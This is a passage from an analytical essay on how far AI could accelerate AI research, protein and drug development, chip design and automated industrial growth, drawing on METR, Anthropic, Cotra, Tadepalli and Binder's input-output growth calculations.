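Proofs would therefore move human effort from reading code to stating requirements. That could save a lot of time, because a specification is usually shorter than the program and people can reuse it when the code changes. Somebody would still have to gather the requirements, for example by asking the operators what should happen when a sensor fails.

### AI research as the closed loop

The fourth premise, about using capacity to expand capacity, applies most directly to AI research. AI experiments often produce a numerical score, so agents can check many of their own results.

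Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

The best outside evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data on test scores, computing and headcount, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

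Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

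*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on Drexler's second premise, but outsiders can't examine the reasons for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

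Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

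### How a tenfold gain could become a twofold one

Doubling the overall pace of progress probably requires much more than doubling the research work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, and the two growth rates add together. If each normally supplies half the progress and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

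Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same compute, going two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that it would take roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain.

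| Quantity | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | more than 45 |
| Researchers' work | about 10 |
| Progress in methods | 2 to 3 |
| Overall progress of models | about 2 |

These figures cover different periods, and Cotra derived the two middle rows from the last one, so the table isn't independent proof that gains shrink at each step. The staff's twelvefold estimate agrees with hers, but it is the kind of self-report that proved unreliable in METR's trial.

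Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under that formula, tripling the pace takes more than seven times the labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only three times if it also triples. After accounting for growth in experiment compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about compute for experiments.

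### Whether the loop could sustain itself

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That assumes each improvement pays for the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when it would do so with a fixed number of chips and researchers. His model has two conditions. AI must keep taking over tasks that only people could do, or those tasks become the bottleneck. It must also do more research per chip, or the same computing power spreads ever more thinly over the growing list of tasks. He expresses each condition as a return on research:

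efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Here η measures how much research output per chip rises with better technology, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do falls with it. λ is lower when parallel projects duplicate each other, β is higher when the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed one, so that doubling total research effort more than doubles what it yields.

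Tadepalli uses past trends to estimate a capability return of 3.45 and an efficiency return of 1.07, which is barely above the threshold. These estimates are uncertain enough that either condition could fail, and the loop sustains itself in 49% of his simulations. It never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

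The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even when both conditions hold. If labour and experiment compute carried equal weight and had an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited AI labour could at most double the pace at which methods improve with compute fixed. Cotra's range of two to three times would then be at or beyond the limit. If Anthropic reached that range without adding experiment compute, the elasticity must be higher than one half. If it added a lot of compute, we can learn little from its acceleration about how far AI labour can go alone.

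Copies of Claude also run on chips, so a company that assigns more copies to research has fewer chips left for experiments and training. More efficient software can get more work out of each chip, but beyond that the company needs more chips and the electricity to run them, which requires factories, power stations and data centres that people have to build.

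## Designing and testing physical products

Physical products take longer to develop than software because engineers have to make each version before they can test it. A test suite can check new code within minutes, but testing a new recipe for the water company's membrane means casting a sheet and running river water through it for weeks. AI might write a hundred recipes in an afternoon, but the plant will open sooner only if each round of testing gets shorter or the engineers need fewer rounds.

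### Four kinds of delay

A test can be slow for four reasons. Somebody has to make the test object, a physical or biological process has to run its course, the testers need enough cases to rule out chance, and an authority may have to give its approval.

| Delay | For the water company | How AI could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the test object | Casting a new membrane | Better first designs, robots that make many versions at once | Machine time and materials |
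| Waiting for a process | Dirt builds up over a summer | Simulation, early signs that predict the result | The full wait, wherever predictions are unreliable |
| Collecting enough cases | Samples must include storms and algal blooms | Designs with larger benefits, better choice of samples | Rare events |
| Waiting for approval | The health authority reviews the results | Faster preparation and checking of documents | The authority's own deliberation |

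AI can also help engineers choose which versions to make. If a membrane recipe has five ingredients and each can be added in ten different amounts, there are 100,000 possible recipes. Software can fit a statistical model to the first fifty results, then pick the next fifty recipes from those that look promising or whose results would be most informative. Engineers can then find a good membrane after testing a tiny fraction of the possible recipes. They still need several rounds of testing, because the choice of each batch depends on the results of the one before.

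The wait for a physical process is harder to shorten. Engineers sometimes use dirtier water to foul a membrane in days instead of months, and AI could help them work out how well these faster tests predict performance in normal use. A reliable simulation would remove the wait altogether.

The number of cases depends heavily on how good the design is. In a drug trial that compares two groups, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, need roughly:

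patients per group ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Here d is the drug's average effect and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. If s is 250 and d is 50, each group needs 400 patients. A drug with twice the effect needs only 100 per group. If hospitals recruit 20 patients a month across the two groups, the trial of the stronger drug fills in 10 months instead of 40. AI could therefore save far more time by finding a stronger drug than by analysing the results faster.

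### Designing proteins in two days

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Designing a binder, a new protein that attaches to a chosen target, used to take specialists weeks or months. Drexler says the difficulty of protein design held back molecular machinery for 40 years, until AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures) and newer design models removed that obstacle.

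Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test on 15 targets. Two Claude models each had 48 hours to design binders for many targets at once. They chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran publicly available design programs and selected the best candidates, without scientific guidance from people after the initial instructions. One of the models also worked on each target separately. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound their targets. Only one target had no binder. The success rates were 23% and 27% in the 48-hour sessions and 35% when one model worked on the targets separately, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

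That typical rate comes from a public database of campaigns with different targets and methods, so the comparison isn't controlled. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, had run design competitions on some of the same targets, which allow a closer comparison. For a protein called RBX1, 40% of one Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs.

The higher success rate saves time mainly when it spares the designers a second round. If each design independently has a 12.5% chance of binding, a laboratory must test 23 designs to be 95% sure of finding a binder. At 27%, it needs only 10. But it tests them all together, so testing 10 takes about as long as testing 23. Faster design saves time in every round. If design took four weeks and testing took two, cutting design to two days would shorten a round from 42 days to 16, and testing would then take up almost 90%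 of the round.

This also makes it doubtful that design "will again be the bottleneck," as Drexler expects, during the several more generations of materials and devices that he says separate today's proteins from advanced molecular machinery. Testing is already the slower step for binders, and a machine with many interacting parts would probably need even more of it.

### Automated laboratories

Automation can shorten some of this testing. At Adaptyv, a person or an AI agent submits a protein sequence online. Machines build DNA that encodes the protein, and robots mix it with the parts of a cell that make proteins, so nobody has to grow living cells. Instruments then measure how tightly each protein binds to its target. Adaptyv says results take a couple of weeks. It estimates that anyone with a laptop and a couple of thousand dollars could now run, in a few weeks, a project that would have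 occupied a whole laboratory for a year.

That price must be for a small project. When Claude worked on each target separately, Anthropic allowed up to 2,500 hours of computing on high-end chips per target, which would cost $5,000 even at $2 an hour.

Laboratories of this kind raise throughput more easily than they shorten lead time. If a laboratory tested 1,320 proteins in two weeks, it would average 94 a day, but the designer would still wait two weeks for an answer. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which has a robotic laboratory for hire, reported a larger experiment. GPT-5 planned six rounds of tests on more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells, using the results of each round to plan the next. The best mixture cut the cost of making one test protein by 40%. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures.

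Some groups have also shortened the physical wait. Earlier automated chemistry systems typically let each reaction settle before measuring it. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a system that keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a narrow channel and takes a measurement every half second. It collects at least ten times as much data in the same time.

Fast experiments are less useful if their results are unreliable. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which mixes and heats powders to make new materials, tried 355 recipes in 17 days. Its developers reported 41 new compounds. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the software had misread many results and that the lab had found no new materials.

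Robots also can't yet do most kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive (cited in Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

### From a molecule to a medicine

A binder has passed only the first few tests on the way to becoming a drug. Researchers must still show that they can manufacture it reliably, that it works in living cells, and that it is safe and effective in animals and people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator, for the three phases of human trials:

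| Phase | Number of people | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: signs of benefit | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Together, these rates mean that only about 6% of drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

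Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows that AI has shortened some parts of this process more than others. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. By early 2021, after about 18 months, it had a candidate ready for safety studies. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the drug entered Phase 3, its largest trial, only in July 2026, more than five years later.

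A larger trial is necessary because the earlier Phase 2 trial, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, had promising but uncertain results. It gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups were so small that the ranges of uncertainty for these two results overlapped.

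Insilico reported in 2025 that 22 of its projects took an average of 13 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for conventional projects. If a drug normally takes four years to reach that point and eight more to reach patients, cutting the first stage to 13 months would make the whole process only 1.3 times as fast.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. This is weak evidence against AI drug design, because few drugs designed in 2021 could have finished their trials by then. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is the closest to approval. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it beat a rival product in a direct comparison. pharmaphorum expects the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). People dispute whether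 zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, because its designers combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics.

AI may eventually help more by reducing failures. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The samples are small, but the pattern is plausible because AI can design a molecule that the body tolerates and that blocks the intended protein, while Phase 2 tests whether blocking that protein helps patients. If AI chose targets well enough to double the Phase 2 success rate, about twice as many of the drugs entering trials would reach patients, though each one might still take just as long.

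### Chips

Engineers can simulate the logic of a computer chip far more completely than a drug's effect on a patient, because people wrote the rules the logic follows. In *Design Conductor* (2026), the startup Verkor reported that an AI agent had turned a 219-word description into the full layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent used manufacturing rules made for university research, so no factory could build that exact layout.

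Manufacturing a chip usually takes about three months or more because each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps. If engineers find a serious fault afterwards, they may have to correct the design and wait again. In a 2024 industry survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, the lowest share in the survey's two decades. Mistakes in the logic were the most common cause of failure.

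AI could therefore save time by reducing failures, even if factories get no faster. If each failure adds five months, raising the success rate from 14% to 64% would save an average of 2.5 months per project. The survey predates current AI agents, so the rate may already have improved, though chips have also become more complex.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up, and many scientists say this is happening. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage,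 such as running experiments or collecting data.

Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's work. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, such a scientist gains at most a little over five. In laboratory sciences, the check may itself be an experiment, as Codreanu explained to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

The survey is good evidence of where scientists feel held up, but weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up discovery. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Scientists may also misjudge the time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did. A growing backlog doesn't rule out faster progress, because a laboratory's queue of ideas, like a queue of code awaiting review, can lengthen even while the laboratory tests more of them. Whether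 the extra experiments lead to more discoveries depends on the quality of the ideas, which the researchers didn't examine, though about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

Usage records show what scientists do with AI without relying on their memories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary of it, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used Claude for most physical tasks.

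In the same study's scenarios for statistics and computer science, research output roughly doubles with current AI and grows up to 15 or 16 times if AI does every step that isn't physical. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and they apply to fields where researchers can do most of their testing on a computer.

### What limits progress besides intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the same question for much more powerful AI in a 2024 essay. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of AI copies, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit them:

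- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow;
- a lack of data;
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict;
- human constraints, including laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

The first of these includes both making a test object and waiting for a process to finish. The need for enough cases falls under lack of data, and the need for approval falls under human constraints.

Despite these limits, Amodei predicts that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more capable researchers, because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another. He is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because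 some experiments must follow others and each takes time.

One of his main examples, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, is weaker than he suggests. He says CRISPR could have arrived much earlier because scientists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system it comes from. Japanese researchers did notice the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Scientists turned that system into a gene-editing tool about five years later. Smarter researchers might have made each step sooner, but much of the delay came before the crucial 2007 result.

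The forecast also depends on fast clinical trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to measure the benefit. The sample-size formula supports this. He cites the rapid approval of Covid-19 vaccines and considers about a year from start to finish compatible with his forecast. At that rate, researchers could make five attempts at a treatment in five years, improving it after each failure, whereas at four years per attempt they could complete only two in a decade.

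### How far prediction can replace experiments

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example with laboratory models or simulations that predict a drug's effects in people. Protein design is the best evidence for this view. AlphaFold often saves researchers months of laboratory work to determine a protein's structure, and better design programs help them make fewer useless proteins.

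Prediction works unusually well in protein design, for reasons that don't apply to every kind of product. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over about 50 years. A binder's success in a test tube also depends mainly on two molecules, and a laboratory can check it within weeks. Even so, none of Claude's 90 designs for one of the 15 targets worked, which the researchers learned only by testing them.

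The long-term safety of a drug is the hardest case. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would need to observe about 30,000 people. If the harm takes ten years to appear, they also have to wait ten years, however many people they recruit.

AI could still shorten this wait for drugs that resemble existing ones. Hospitals have decades of records on millions of patients, and AI might find an early change in the blood that reliably preceded a later harm. Researchers could then look for that change after a few months instead of waiting for the harm. But no such records exist for a drug that acts on the body in an entirely new way, so researchers would have to collect them from its first patients.

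## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Somebody still has to build a water plant after its design has passed every test, and the number of plants a country can build each year depends on its factories and workers. A company that opens a second membrane factory today must hire people to run it, often from other factories that then produce less. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out buildings and equipment. Binder says the main reason is that additional factories would have nobody to staff them.

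Full automation would remove that limit. If machines could do every production task, factories could make the robots and computers that run the next factory, as well as its walls and equipment. Each round of building would then increase the capacity for the next, which is Drexler's fourth premise applied to physical industry. The result would be an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows at an accelerating rate as automated factories build more automated factories.

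### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to speed up in three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more of themselves. Eventually, production shifts to nanotechnology, using machines small enough to build things atom by atom.

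While people still do the physical work, they might wear phones with cameras so that AI can watch and advise them. AI could also plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the combined gain by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10

The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average firms. The last factor applies if AI does the office work and office workers move to manual jobs. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that output could grow tenfold in this way within a few years.

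This multiplication probably overstates the gain, because it treats workers as the only thing in short supply. Twice as many people can't cast twice as many pumps if the foundry's furnaces are already full. Most plants have some idle hours, but according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, running American plants around the clock, except during maintenance, would raise the maximum growth rate of automated industry by only about 40%. A tenfold increase in output would therefore need many new factories too.

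Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to accelerate later than AI itself, because office work produces documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, whereas data on how people fit pipes is expensive to collect. They also expect industry to accelerate more slowly. They estimate that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI methods doubles every year or less, while each doubling in robot technology takes one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI model once it has trained it, but has to build factories before it can make millions of a robot it has perfected.

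For nanotechnology, they argue that smaller machines can reproduce faster, and use animals as a guide to the limit. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Organisms with brains can therefore reproduce quickly, but flies and rats don't have to make turbines or computer chips. Nobody has yet built the kind of machines this phase requires.

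### An example with two industries

An imaginary country has 100 identical machines. Fifty make steel, each producing 10 tonnes a year. The other 50 each build one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel. In a year, the country therefore makes 500 tonnes of steel and uses it all to build 50 new machines. Ten old machines wear out during the year, so the country gains 40, a growth rate of 40%.

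If every machine needs a worker and the country has only 100 workers, the 40 extra machines stand idle. If robots can do the work, all the machines can run, but the builders have to make the robots too. Suppose a robot takes a quarter as much steel and factory time as a machine. The builders can then finish only 40 machines a year, each with its own robot. After replacing the ten that wear out, the country gains 30, so it grows at 30% a year, and the number of workers no longer limits growth.

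This is the country's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if people reinvest all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. The country can grow this fast only with the right mix of industries. If 60 machines made steel, the other 40 could use only 400 of the 600 tonnes, so growth would be slower.

New machines can start work as soon as they are ready, so the growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is then:

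doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ growth rate ≈ 0.69 ÷ growth rate

At 0.40 a year, the stock of machines doubles in about 1.7 years, and at 0.30 in 2.3 years.

### From business accounts to a growth rate

Binder does the same calculation for the United States, with about 400 industries instead of two. His main source is the government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict the country's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points.

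The tables show what each industry uses up, such as the steel and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other government accounts list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder uses these to work out how much capital each industry needs for each dollar of annual output. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that companies use but don't own. He then allows for depreciation, the loss of value as capital wears out or becomes outdated. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and buildings 2% to 4%.

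Finally, he looks for the mix of industries in which every industry grows at the same rate and nothing is left over:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year, and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials and services that industries use up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital that industries need. In the imaginary country, A contains the 10 tonnes of steel in each machine, D contains the tenth of machines that wear out each year, and B contains the machines that the steelworks and builders must have in place. For a real economy, A, B and D have many more entries, but a standard theorem guarantees that one solution grows fastest.

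In that solution, construction rises from under 5% of output to almost 20%, machinery rises from about 1% to 17%, and consumer goods fall to almost nothing.

The next table gives the growth rate as Binder adds one burden after another. "Emergency" use means that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for necessary maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate with plants used as now | Growth rate in emergency use | Doubling time in emergency use |
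|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus delays before new capital is in use | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption of part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

All these figures describe how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work in it, not when or whether that will happen. A forum post sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, praised Binder's analyses for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but added that they "say very little about its likelihood." Binder argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

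### What each burden costs

Binder assumes that the robots and servers that replace workers are cheap, so replacing workers lowers the growth rate only slightly. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working day and night, does the work of about four people. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and provides enough computing to replace more than 100. On these assumptions, a robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. But the economy can't double that quickly, because the robot also needs a factory and steel.

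In Binder's table in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots ten times as expensive and using ten times as much computing per worker cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. These figures don't support the claim in his August essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth.

The faster the economy is growing, the more growth it loses while waiting for factories to be finished. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, capital that went straight to work would multiply almost fivefold in two years. Because the growth rate and the loss from waiting affect each other, Binder repeats the calculation until the two are consistent. The next table shows growth rates for different average waits, before accounting for costlier mining and energy.

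| Average wait for equipment | No wait for buildings | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About five weeks | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Six months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Builders add materials gradually, so materials sit in an unfinished factory for an average of about half the construction time. For a factory that takes a year to build, the average delay is about six months, which is the figure Binder uses in his main results.

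Consumption is the largest burden and the hardest to predict, since it depends on what people choose. Binder's figure comes from a standard economic model of how people weigh spending now against having more later. Rivalry between countries could increase reinvestment, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outgrow one that reinvested half.

American industry doesn't seem able to reproduce itself unusually fast. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and got an average of 0.54 a year, excluding Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. The figure for the United States was also 0.54, while Germany's was 0.39 and France's was 0.68.

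Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of about a year for robots, using simpler methods. In one, they note that American manufacturing annually produces about half the value of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run the factories better. But they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this approach, and it uses data from the same government agency, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

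The true maximum could be higher, because Binder assumes the production methods of 2017. Companies designed those methods around people, who need light, breaks and room to stand. Costs also tend to fall as an industry makes more of something. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, a stock of robots that at first doubled every year would double every six months after three years.

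### Metals and energy

Growth at these rates would use up the best ores. When the share of metal in an ore halves, miners have to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. The copper content of mined ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates how much more capital each tonne of metal would need in a larger economy:

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
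|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium and other rare earths | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases barely affect the total, because mining is a small part of the economy and most of the metal in a fast-growing economy would be steel. Binder calculates that they would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most wiring. Dysprosium is harder to replace because it is used in strong magnets that keep working when hot, and ordinary ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much energy.

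Oil is a much tighter limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains recoverable. An economy that doubles every 14 months would reach that size in less than three years.

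Coal and natural gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy instead ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs Binder's source projects for 2030, the emergency growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. With nuclear power it would be 0.50. The 0.70 in his main table is therefore too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels at those costs. An economy growing at 0.45 doubles in 18 months, before accounting for delays and consumption.

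In the discussion version of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources won't stop growth, because people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. But they mostly did so while growth was a few per cent a year, which gave them decades to find substitutes. A reader added that no physical law requires solar panels to take a year to generate the energy used to make them, since sunlight-powered plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two. This is a fair point about the ultimate limits of technology, but Binder's calculation starts from the panels people can make now.

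### Why growth would start slowly

An economy can reach its von Neumann rate only when it has the right mix of industries, and today's economies mostly serve consumers. Suppose 70 of the imaginary country's 100 machines make consumer goods, 15 make steel and 15 build machines, and that robots to run them cost nothing. The machines that build machines finish only 15 a year. Ten of those replace worn-out ones, so the country starts out growing at 5% a year, compared with its maximum of 40%.

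If people keep the 70 consumer-goods machines running and put every extra machine into steel and machine building, growth speeds up as those two industries expand:

| Total machines | Years since the start | Years for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 800 | 10.1 | 2.1 |

Later doublings take closer and closer to 1.7 years, the time it would take if no machines made consumer goods.

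Binder finds a similar pattern with 71 real industries. If AI that could do all human work arrived today, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. It would grow slowly at first because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

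Binder expects the early years to feel more like a shortage than abundance. Investors would bid against each other for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Factories might even employ more people than before.

In his model, a planner directs each industry's output to wherever it does most for growth and consumption. Real investors would have to guess which machines would be scarce two years later, and some would guess wrong. A wealthy government might come close to the planned speed in an emergency, but four years is better seen as an estimate for a well-managed build-out.

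### What the accounts average out

The input-output tables are in dollars, which can hide a shortage of one particular machine. The calculation treats every dollar of machinery as interchangeable, whether it is spent on simple conveyors or on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. But the most advanced chip plants all need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, so ASML's output limits how many of those plants can be built.

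The data on capital are even coarser, covering only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives each detailed industry the average of its group, so he treats a chip plant like the average electronics factory. The accounts have no robot industry of the kind he needs, so he assembles one from machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, and assumes its factories resemble car factories. He also treats the United States as a closed economy, although its factories depend on foreign suppliers.

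These shortcuts probably matter more for the build-out than for the later growth rate. In the early years, a few specialised suppliers could delay everybody else, but an economy that had already doubled several times would have built the factories for its scarce machines or found other ways to do the same job. Leontief's success with steel doesn't settle the question, because his forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, whereas here machinery's share of the economy would have to become 16 times as large.

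### Whether AI could run the machines

Binder's case also depends on AI being able to do physical work. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, he means AI that can do essentially everything a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. People already fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery remotely, so an AI that could do all remote work could also operate machines. This is nearly true by definition, since an AI that can prove theorems but can't drive a crane isn't AGI in Binder's sense. Difficulties with robots would therefore delay AGI rather than arise after it.

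The share of work that needs a robot body may be smaller than it seems. For part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder went through the tasks in the jobs that a self-reproducing economy would need, mostly jobs in heavy industry. Binder concluded that more than half of the work would be unnecessary without people or could be done remotely, such as paperwork and scheduling. About 6% is operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% is inspection or reading instruments. The remaining 33% requires movement and dexterity.

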